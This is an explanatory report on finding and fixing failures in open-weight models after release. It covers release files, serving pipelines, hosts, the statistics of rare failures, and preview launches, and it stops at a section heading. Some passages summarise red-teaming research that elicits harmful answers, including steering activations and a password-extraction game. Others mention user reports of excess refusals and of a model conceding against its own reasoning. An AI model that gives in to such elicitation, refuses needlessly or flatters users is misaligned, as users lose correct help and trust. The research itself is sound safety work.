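# Finding and fixing failures in open-weight models after release

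## What is released with an open-weight model, and who sees it in use

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Most of the prominent ones are large language models, programs that continue a given text one fragment at a time. Their developers test them for months and then post the files on a public site such as Hugging Face. Within days, companies and private users are running the model with prompts, software and hardware that the developer never tried, and some failures appear only then. The model may refuse harmless requests, repeat one sentence until it reaches a length limit, or produce a command that the surrounding software can't read. The cause can be in the weights or in any of the programs that carry text to and from them. Post-release monitoring means finding, diagnosing and fixing such failures.

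### The files in a release

GLM-5.3, a large model for coding that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, is a typical case. Z.ai's repository *GLM-5.3* (2026) on Hugging Face contains these parts:

| Part | What it is for | In GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | 141 files, about 753 billion parameters, 756 GB |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered fragments (tokens) and back | Two files |
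| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact format used in training | One file |
| Configuration | Describes the network's structure and number formats to the software that runs it | One file |
| Sampling settings | Default rules for choosing each next token | One file |
| Model card and licence | Instructions, test conditions and terms of use | Two files |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, and the same model often comes in several. They differ in quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory, with some loss of accuracy. Z.ai's default checkpoint for GLM-5.3 uses 8 bits for 751 billion of its 753 billion parameters, and the configuration file lists the layers that stay at higher precision. For the previous model, GLM-5.2, Z.ai's code repository *GLM-5* gave the plain name to the 16-bit weights and a suffix to the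 8-bit ones. vLLM's serving guide, *GLM-5.3*, points out that Z.ai swapped the names for the new model, so the plain name now refers to the 8-bit weights. An operator who updates only the version number in a script therefore also changes the precision.

Some of what a user needs to run a model as intended is only in the documentation. A reasoning model like GLM-5.3 writes out its thinking before it answers, and by default its chat template leaves the thinking from earlier turns in the prompt. In its model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai advises chat services to switch on an option that removes this earlier thinking. If a service's engineers miss this advice, the service will still run without errors, but in a configuration that Z.ai doesn't recommend for chat.

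### One prompt, from text to answer

One of the sample prompts attached to the *GLM-5.3* repository is "What is 84 * 3 / 2?", but the question rarely reaches the weights in that form. A harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, feeds back results and keeps the conversation going, may first add pages of instructions and a list of tools. The chat template then arranges everything in order: a fixed opening, a system line reading "Reasoning Effort: Max", a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn and its reasoning. This step can already introduce a fault, because the template recognises only the effort levels low, high and max and uses max for anything else. A user who asks for "medium" therefore gets the most expensive setting without warning.

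Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each marker has its own number. If a program encodes a marker as ordinary text instead, the model receives a sequence unlike those in its training, and its answer can be worse even though the prompt looks right on screen.

The numbers go to the inference engine, the software that runs the weights and produces text. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The engine passes the tokens through the network's layers and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which small routers pick eight sub-networks for each token, so each token uses only about 39 billion parameters.

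Engines use shortcuts to save memory and time. The standard command in vLLM's guide stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) at 8-bit precision. It also uses a small extra part of the model to draft five tokens ahead, which the full model then checks. Neither shortcut should change the answer much, but both depend on code that varies with the hardware. The guide's command for AMD chips selects different computing routines and limits the text to 524,288 tokens, half of what the model supports.

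The scores still have to become one token. The engine divides each score zᵢ by a number T, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. Top-p sampling then keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and the engine draws from that group. Suppose the top four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Setting p to 0.95 keeps only the first three. Setting it to 1.0 keeps the whole vocabulary, including tokens that would produce nonsense.

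Developers choose different values for temperature and top-p. The settings file for GLM-5, an earlier model in the family, gives a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, according to *GLM-5*, a duplicate posted by the Hugging Face user ASI233. Another 2026 release, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, comes with example code that sets both to 0.8. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with a top-p of 0.95 on some benchmarks and 1.0 on others. So a company that reuses one model's settings for the next changes the output without changing the weights, and "the developer's settings" can be ambiguous even for a single model.

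The engine appends the chosen token and repeats the computation until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit. GLM-5's settings file lists three end tokens, and an engine that recognises only one of them can run past the proper end of an answer. Finally, parsers separate the reasoning from the answer and turn requests for tools into a form that a harness can execute. The command in vLLM's guide specifies a parser for each job, but the one-line vLLM command on the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* specifies neither. Both commands load the same weights, but for someone who copies the short one, tool calls may fail or arrive as plain text, and that person may well blame the model.

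The right answer is 126. If the user gets something else, nothing in the reply shows which of these steps went wrong.

### Who runs the model, and what each party sees

A host is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells or gives away access to it. Users reach the model through an endpoint, a network address that takes in prompts and returns answers. OpenRouter is a routing service that forwards each request to one of many hosts and tries another if the first returns an error. The developer is often the first host. On August 18, a week before the weights came out, OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3* (2026) showed a single price and speed for GLM-5.3. By late October, OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026) listed 35 hosts for the model. A month later it listed 49 endpoints, with speeds from 25 to 224 tokens per second. Some hosts run more than one endpoint.

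A developer knows which weights, template and engine version produced each answer on its own endpoint, and it can keep the prompts if its terms with customers allow that. Engineers usually treat this setup as the reference implementation, the standard of correct behaviour to which they compare other setups. The model card *GLM-5* shows that Z.ai offers its models through an API and a chat site, so it gets traffic (requests from real users and their programs) from both.

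Any other host has the same view of its own customers' use, but can't see anyone else's. It knows its engine, its chips and how busy they are. It may not know how the model should behave, and its choices can make comparison hard. For example, Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the model with a context window of 32,000 tokens, though the model supports about a million. In one of its own tests, Z.ai let GLM-5.3 write up to 163,840 tokens in a single answer. A task that needs an answer that long can't finish on Featherless because of the host's context limit, not a fault in the weights.

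Hosts also differ in what data they keep. OpenRouter sorts them into three groups: those that do not routinely store anything after processing, those that may retain prompts and responses only to prevent abuse, and those that retain data for a stated period and in some cases train on it. The first group appeals to customers with confidential data, but storing no conversations makes debugging harder. When a customer complains of a garbled answer, the host has to ask the customer to reproduce it.

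A routing service has the widest view of how models are used, but it keeps little detail. OpenRouter records metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens and the delay. It keeps the text only if the customer opts in, or in exceptional cases such as suspected child abuse material and endpoints whose terms allow retention to combat abuse. It also samples a small number of prompts to sort them into categories. Metadata is useful for detecting outages. For one day in October, OpenRouter put the availability of GLM-5.3 at 99.78%, and said it would have been 95.68% if failed requests had not been moved to another host. But these figures count a nonsensical answer as a success if it arrives on time. Metadata might reveal that a model is stuck in a loop, because the reply would be suspiciously long, but it would not reveal a wrong sum.

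The same October page lists the public applications that send the model the most tokens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came first with 2.51 trillion, and of the next few programs, those with a description were also agents. People who use these agents reach the model through a harness and see only what the harness displays.

Other people run the model on their own machines, where no outside party need see anything. The full GLM-5.3 requires a server with eight large graphics processors, but others have made smaller versions. OrcaRouter's *GLM 5.3 MLX* offers versions for Apple computers at 2, 3, 4 and 6 bits, and the *GLM-5.3* card links to 37 quantized versions in all. The hardware also varies widely. The developer's own paper, the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), describes adapting that model to seven Chinese chip platforms. Z.ai gets a download count, which was 410,074 in one month,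 but this doesn't show how many copies are running, which engine they use, or how well they work.

### What the developer cannot see or take back

Finding and fixing failures in an open-weight model differs in two ways from monitoring a closed model, whose weights stay with the company that made it. First, the developer of an open-weight model sees only the traffic on its own endpoint.

A closed developer doesn't necessarily read everything either. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, but OpenAI retains nothing under its arrangements with some business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from businesses that use its strongest models, while OpenAI was testing a system that would send it a narrow safety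 signal without the underlying text. Both companies can still make some form of monitoring a condition of using their models. Z.ai can set terms for customers of its own service, but it can't impose monitoring on people who run the model on their own servers.

It is hard to say how much of a model's use its developer doesn't see. In OpenRouter's late November figures, the busiest endpoint for GLM-5.3 handled 31% of the tokens, and every other endpoint handled less than 9%. Unless Z.ai runs several of the larger endpoints, most of that traffic went to other hosts. The figures leave out people who use a host directly or run the model at home, so they can't show Z.ai's share of total use.

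For the rest, the developer depends on what people choose to report. The discussion page for *GLM-5.3* has threads such as "More refusals than 5.2" and "Model concedes even when its reasoning shows disagreement", along with a request from November to make the chat template work in llama.cpp. The request concerns a specific file and program, but the reported increase in refusals could come from the weights, a host's added instructions or a change in settings, and someone has to find out which before it can be fixed. People also choose whether to post, so the number of threads is a poor measure of how common a problem is.

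The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or replace copies that others hold. OpenAI can change the model behind its endpoint, and every later request gets the new one. Z.ai can change its own endpoint and repository, and it altered the GLM-5.3 repository on September 4, ten days after creating it. Anyone who had already downloaded the files kept the old ones until they fetched them again. Third-party conversions have to be updated separately. QuantTrio's *GLM-5-AWQ*, a compressed version of GLM-5, includes its own chat template, configuration and sampling settings. If Z.ai corrects the originals, these stay the same until QuantTrio updates them.

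## Why tests before release miss failures that public traffic finds

A developer would much rather find a fault before it releases the weights. But even a large test programme sends a model far fewer requests than the public does, and test requests usually differ from those users send. The difference in size is the easier of these two problems to work out.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

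Suppose a failure occurs with probability p on each request, independently of all the others. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that they reveal it at least once is therefore

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, a developer who runs 5,000 tests has a 39% chance of seeing it and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the released model gets ten million requests a day, the failure will happen about 1,000 times a day.

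Ten million is a realistic figure. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues counted 760.5 million model calls in a sample from one week of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. If one call in 10,000 had failed, that sample would have contained about 76,000 failures.

The same formula also limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose all n tests pass. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

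(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 5,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, according to a statistical estimate called the rule of three. At ten million requests a day, that rate would produce 6,000 failures a day.

Testing a prompt only once can also miss failures, because random sampling means a prompt that gets a good answer once may get a bad one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 plainly harmful requests and five open-weight chat models. When they took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000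 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These percentages need some caution because another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes accumulate over repeated draws just as the failures do. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 draws. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

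Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of almost every request. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A tester who asks the original question thousands of times and gets only refusals therefore learns very little about how the model will respond to the next user, who will phrase it differently.

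Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues found a method that needs less. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common, and draw answers from this altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and count harmless answers as zero. The average over all draws estimates the original model's failure rate. This technique, importance sampling, gave roughly the same estimates from 1,000 draws as ordinary sampling did from 10,000. It requires access to the weights, which anyone can get for an open-weight model. But the tester must also know which behaviour to make more common, so the technique can't measure the rate of a failure that nobody has thought of.

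### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

After some months of testing, a team will have a list of failures sorted into kinds. It would like to know how much is missing from the list. Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this sort during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. In the Good–Turing estimate, one counts the kinds that have turned up exactly once. If there are N₁ of these among n observed failures, then

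P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n

With 200 failures, of which 30 are the only example of their kind, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

This works because any of the 200 failures could have arrived last. It would then have been new only if no other failure on the list was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. In general, if kind i makes up a share qᵢ of all failures, the expected value of N₁/n is Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that a failure following n − 1 others belongs to none of their kinds.

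The 15% is a share of failures, so its practical meaning depends on how often the model fails. If one request in 1,000 fails, about one in 6,700 fails in an unlisted way. At ten million requests a day, users would run into unlisted kinds of failure about 1,500 times on the first day. The estimate can't be used to predict how serious these failures will be or how many different kinds there will be.

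The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its failures. If engineers file every case of garbled text under one heading, fewer kinds of failure have a single example, so the estimate falls even though the model is no better. Duplicates also lower the estimate. A tester who reruns one faulty script 50 times adds 50 failures to the total (n) without increasing the number of kinds seen only once (N₁).

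### Forecasting the worst prompt

Neither of these calculations accounts for near misses. A model that passes a test may have had a one-in-five or a one-in-a-billion chance of failing it, and both count as a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to use a small number of tests to predict the worst failures among a very large number of requests.

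They start by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance p that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero for prompts that have never produced a failure. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and rank the prompts by it. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern at the top of such a ranking. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores log S(ψ) is close to a straight line:

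log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the point where S reaches 1/n. That point is their forecast for the worst of n prompts.

As a simplified example of the extension, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. As the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of p shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. On a straight line in ψ, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, so the forecast elicitation probability is about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 tests would learn from this forecast that a much larger group of users would probably find a prompt that fails quite often.

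In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, based on the assumption that all the scores followed a bell curve, were too low in 72% of cases.

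Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 requests would get a particular harmful answer. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The method was therefore roughly accurate when the number of requests grew by two to three orders of magnitude. They hope it extends to billions of requests, but they had no practical way to check.

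A further limitation is that most of the experiments measured only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the network, and didn't count other sentences with the same content. In a smaller experiment, they drew many answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts for the worst prompt were still good.

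Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues estimated harm probabilities for 7,725 reworded requests, then used a random 30% of them as a test set to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the trial was easy because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same question in both sets.

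Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on prompts that real people had written. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. It was this far off even though the second set was only eight times the size of the first, a much smaller increase than in the 2025 paper's forecasts.

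Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The top scores may follow an upward curve instead of a straight line, so that the worst prompts are worse than the line suggests, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. To study the second case, they built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Without attacks in the test set, the line described only ordinary prompts, and extending it gave no warning of the attacks.

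Their remedy is to train the model itself until its worst scores lie near the line. On the toxic WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error in forecasts for one small model by a factor of 3.2. They tried the approach on models of up to 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, so developers can't yet rely on it before a release.

### When tests and use are different samples

The detection formula, the Good–Turing estimate and the extreme-value forecast all assume that each test prompt is like a random pick from the requests users will later send. Jones and colleagues met this condition by design, because one model wrote all the prompts for each substance from one instruction.

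Requests can be sorted into types. If type k makes up a share wₖ of use and the model fails on it with probability pₖ, the failure rate in use is Σ wₖpₖ. If the same type makes up a share vₖ of the tests, the failure rate in testing is Σ vₖpₖ. What the tests can find depends only on the failure rate in testing.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the requests that combine a very long prompt with a tool call, and never on anything else. If these requests make up 1% of use, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, as in the first example. But if they make up only 0.1% of the tests, a 95% chance of finding the failure takes about 300,000 tests instead of 30,000. If the test set contains no such requests, no number of tests will find it. The rule of three will still give a low upper limit on the failure rate, but only for requests like those in the test set, which can't trigger the failure.

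The Good–Turing estimate goes wrong in the same way. The 15% in the example was the chance that the next failure *in testing* is new. If users send types of requests that the testers never tried, the chance that the next failure in use is new could be far higher.

In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. They also proved that the error can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is large enough, even when the distributions of test and deployment prompts differ only slightly.

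Testers can exploit the mismatch if they know what to look for. Someone who suspects that long prompts combined with tool calls cause failures can send only requests of that type, and then about 300 tests are enough. Red-teamers, who try to provoke failures on purpose, work this way. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones if testers look in the wrong place. Still, in this example, knowing the right type of request reduces the number of tests needed from 300,000 to 300, so it is worthwhile for a developer to find out what people actually send.

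### What people actually send

Researchers used to get real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) and WildChat (2024), which each contain about a million chats between people and chatbots. Both datasets still supply test prompts, as in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment, but they record an earlier way of using models. Newer studies show much more work by coding agents, which call a model repeatedly and use tools until a task is done.

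*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues at the University of Washington, uses logs that two such agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, keep by default. The logs cover the daily work of 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The team published the timings and token counts but removed the text. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft used telemetry from GitHub Copilot's agent for the first week of June 2026. Their records came only from US regions and contained no prompts, answers or code.

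| | GitHub Copilot | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3.2 million | 43 |
| Sessions | 13.5 million | 4,265 |
| Model calls | 760.5 million | 357,161 |
| Tool calls | 774.7 million | 432,510 |
| User requests per session, median | 3 | 1 |
| User requests per session, mean | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Model calls per user request, mean | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Tool calls per user request, mean | 7.6 | 10.8 |
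| Median output per model call | 247 tokens | 214 tokens |
| Sessions in which the agent shortened its history | 7.8% | 9.7% |

The similarity between the two columns matters because the Washington group is tiny and its members all build computer systems professionally. A more serious limitation is that the Washington traces contain only closed models, and Liu and colleagues don't name the 27 or more models in theirs. The pattern probably carries over to open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which people also use heavily through Claude Code.

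OpenRouter's own figures cover a much wider range of uses. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed the metadata of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. New open-weight models were often heavily used within weeks of release, so a developer may have little time to respond to the first complaint before a model is very widely used.

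The median prompt in the Copilot data had 68,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues compare this with earlier records of general model traffic, where the median was 750 tokens for text requests and 1,050 for requests with images or other media. In the Washington traces, the median call had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new ones. For Claude, 1% of calls had more than 918,000 tokens of earlier context, close to GLM-5.3's limit.

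Across all uses, the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, while programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000. A developer who tests with chat-length prompts will see little of how the model behaves at the lengths agents use. Some developers do test long inputs and outputs, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, so the gap between testing and use varies.

**Number of turns.** Zhu and colleagues criticise two standard benchmarks for coding agents, SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), for treating each task as a fresh start. Developers often give an agent one request after another in the same session. Half of the Washington sessions had only one request, so the benchmarks aren't unrealistic for those. But one session in a hundred had 137 requests or more, and a benchmark with one request per task can't reveal a fault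 that appears only after fifty earlier requests.

Long sessions also contain events that short ones lack. When the conversation approaches the model's length limit, the agent replaces older messages with a summary. This happened in only 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens. In 6.4% of sessions, the user or the system switched models partway through, so the new model had to continue a conversation that a different model had partly written.

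The agents in both studies made slightly more tool calls than model calls. The Washington developers' agents used more than 80 tools, but each agent's three most common tools made up over 80% of its calls. Some versions of SWE-bench allow only one tool, a command line, and other benchmarks leave the choice of tools open, so a model's score may depend on tools that few users have.

Tools also fail, and in 9.1% of Copilot's turns (a turn is one user request and everything the agent does in response), the agent went through a long series of failures and retries. The median such turn took 36 model calls, each with over 80,000 tokens of input that included the accumulated error messages. A model that handles a clean task well may behave quite differently when its input includes several pages of its own failed attempts. Test sets that start from a tidy repository produce this kind of input only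 if the model fails repeatedly during the test.

**System prompts.** A system prompt contains the instructions that a service or harness places before the user's words. In the Copilot data, it made up 14% of the input on average, which would be about 9,500 tokens in a prompt of median length. Conversation history made up 48% and tool-call messages 28%, so most of the model's input comes from the harness, the tools and the model's own earlier answers. By contrast, the 313 requests in Angell and colleagues' experiment were mostly about a sentence long. Every harness has its own system prompt, and an outside company can change it at any time after the developer finishes testing.

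According to Aubakirova and colleagues, roleplay, in which the model plays a character in a story or game, accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled on OpenRouter. Programming accounted for 15 to 20%. For Chinese open-weight models, roleplay accounted for about a third, and programming and technology combined for 39%. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench contain no roleplay, so a developer that chose its tests based on coding leaderboards would miss the largest single use of open-weight models.

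The exact shares are uncertain. OpenRouter classified only about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to it in return for a discount. Its classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, perhaps 4% of an average-length prompt. In an agent's request, those characters are likely to be part of the system prompt. The mix has probably also changed since then, given the agents at the top of the GLM-5.3 list.

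The newer studies are less help in choosing which languages to test. The Washington and Copilot datasets contain no text, and the Copilot data comes entirely from the United States. More than half of OpenRouter's usage came from customers with billing addresses outside the United States, which is a reason to test in many languages. But a developer can't infer which ones from billing addresses, since a company in Berlin may well send its prompts in English. The old chat collections remain useful for this because they include what people typed.

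**Sampling settings.** Greedy decoding makes tests easy to repeat, but rerunning one adds almost no information because the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so n in the first formula stays at 1 for each prompt. The experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much such tests can miss. Users mostly get answers sampled at random, with a temperature and top-p chosen by the host, the harness or the user. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Aubakirova and colleagues list temperature or top-p among the fields they describe, so we can't tell from their figures how far real settings differ from the ones developers test.

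**Concurrency.** A tester decides how many requests to send at once, while public traffic varies with the time of day and week. In the Copilot data, daytime peaks reached four to five times the level of the first hour of the week, and volume dropped sharply at night and at weekends. A developer that replays past traffic before launch would still have to reproduce these peaks to catch a load-dependent fault like the one in GLM-5.

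Pauses between requests also affect how the software runs a model. The KV cache saves an engine from processing the whole conversation again at every call, and in the Washington traces it supplied about 96% of input tokens. But memory is limited, and an engine discards old results if the user is slow to reply. In the Copilot data, the engine could usually reuse at least 95% of the input if the user answered within two minutes, but almost none after more than ten minutes. An automated test that sends each message as soon as the last answer arrives therefore never makes the engine recompute a conversation after a long pause.

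## Public endpoints before the weights: previews, anonymous trials and staged releases

A developer can collect realistic requests by letting the public use an unfinished or unpublished model through an endpoint. If something goes wrong, the developer can still correct the weights, the chat template or the settings for every user at once.

Three developers of large open-weight models tried versions of this in 2026, and they left themselves very different amounts of time:

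| Model | Public use began | Weights published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity-Large-Thinking (Arcee AI) | January 27, through an earlier version, Trinity Large Preview | April | About two months |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 14 | August 25 or 28 | 11 to 14 days |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | October 6 | October 29 | 23 days |

The interval limits what a developer can repair. An engineer may be able to correct a chat template in an afternoon, but retraining takes longer, particularly reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Arcee expected its remaining RL to take a month, so two weeks probably allows only small corrections to the weights.

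### A free preview: Trinity Large

Arcee published the weights of Trinity Large Preview and opened its endpoint at the same time, so what users found could help improve only the next version. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, said on the Interconnects podcast that the company called it a preview because it still wanted to do "a whole month of extra RL".

People could use the model for free on OpenRouter until the end of May. OpenRouter's *Arcee AI* recommended it for creative writing, roleplay, voice assistance and coding agents, so Arcee could expect a mix of the main uses of open-weight models.

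Arcee's preview handled 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months, according to NVIDIA, whose chips Arcee used for training. That is about 560 million requests if a typical request had about 6,000 tokens, the average prompt length on OpenRouter in late 2025. It is about 50 million if most requests came from coding agents with prompts of 68,000 tokens, as in the Copilot data. Even at the lower figure, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would have occurred about 5,000 times.

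Someone still has to notice the fault and tell the developer. If N is the number of requests, p the failure rate and r the share of failures that users report, then

expected reports = N × p × r

If users report one failure in 1,000, which is only a guess, 50 million requests would produce five reports of the one-in-10,000 fault in two months. A one-in-a-million fault would produce an average of 0.05 reports, so there is a 95% chance that Arcee would receive none.

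A developer that keeps the conversations can search them for faults instead of waiting for complaints. A simple program can spot an endless loop or a tool call that doesn't parse, which brings r close to 1 for those faults, but it won't spot a plausible wrong answer.

Users who know a developer may store their prompts are likely to leave out contracts, medical notes and private code. A free endpoint attracts hobbyists and people with bulk jobs they wouldn't pay for. The log may therefore contain very few requests like those a bank or a hospital will later send to its own copy of the model.

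Did the preview's users help to improve the next version? Trinity-Large-Thinking scores far higher than the preview, but the interview on Interconnects gives a reason not to credit the users with most of the gain. Shortly before the January launch, Atkins quoted results from the checkpoint that Arcee was then training. They were already close to the final ones:

| Benchmark | Preview | Checkpoint in training, January | Thinking, April |
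|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.2 | 82 | 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 63.3 | 75 | 76.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.0 | Mid-80s | 96.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, 6.8 of the 8.2 points between the preview and the final model were already there before the public sent any requests. Atkins gave round numbers, and the test conditions may have differed. Benchmarks also measure few of the things users complain about, so Arcee may have fixed faults that these scores don't reflect. But in its model card for Trinity-Large-Thinking, Arcee attributes the model's abilities to training on tool use, multi-step tasks and chains of reasoning, and doesn't credit the preview's users with any change.

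Arcee also built the new model from the base model (the network before any assistant training), not from the preview. What Arcee learned from the preview could affect the new model only if Arcee put it into the new training data or the scoring of tasks.

Some of the new model's faults could not have appeared in the preview, because Trinity-Large-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers and the preview doesn't. Arcee warns that if a harness drops this reasoning from the conversation, the model can produce malformed tool calls on complex tasks, for example by placing the call inside the reasoning. The two models also need different tool-call parsers in vLLM, so a harness that worked with the preview could fail with the new model.

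Even the preview's endpoint offered only part of what its published weights can do. OpenRouter described it as running at 8-bit precision with a limit of 128,000 tokens, while the model supports 512,000. The median call in the Washington traces, about 120,000 tokens, would barely have fitted. No amount of use could have revealed a fault that appears only with prompts longer than the limit.

### Unnamed models and comparison sites

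A developer can also offer a model anonymously before releasing its weights. In August 2026, users of OpenRouter and other platforms were trying a popular model called Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. Z.ai then confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3 that also accepts images, and released the weights, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

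The requests in an anonymous trial resemble those on any other free endpoint, but users judge the answers without knowing whether a famous or an obscure laboratory made the model. The developer can find out whether they return to a model they have no reason to favour. It will see fewer serious tasks, because few companies will send important documents to an operator they can't identify. Outsiders also can't test the chat template in another engine or compare hosts, because they don't have the model's files.

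Ox Alpha's popularity is the only documented result of the trial. Z.ai may have changed the model in response to what users sent, but the newsletter doesn't mention it. The later downloads don't prove that the trial worked either. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full GLM-5.3 94,403 times, according to the Italian company noze in *GLM-5.3*. But Flash has fewer than half as many parameters and a simpler licence, which would make it more popular even without the trial.

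LMArena, a site for comparing models, runs anonymous trials of another kind. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that the first wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Anonymous head-to-head voting shows which model people prefer, but it's a poor way to find occasional failures. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival, except that one answer in 200 is gibberish and always loses. Its share of wins falls from 50% to 49.75%, which lowers its rating by less than two points. After 10,000 votes, the 95% margin of error is still about plus or minus seven points, so the rating would not reveal the fault. At ten million requests a day, that fault would produce 50,000 gibberish answers. To find it, the developer would have to read the comparisons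 the model lost, if the site shares them.

Visitors who don't check the answers may also vote for a confident wrong one over a correct one. Most prompts are typed into a browser, without a harness, tools or a long history of earlier requests. And the developer can enter a different model from the one it later publishes, as Meta did in 2025 when it put a separate version of Llama 4 on the site.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks between the API and the weights

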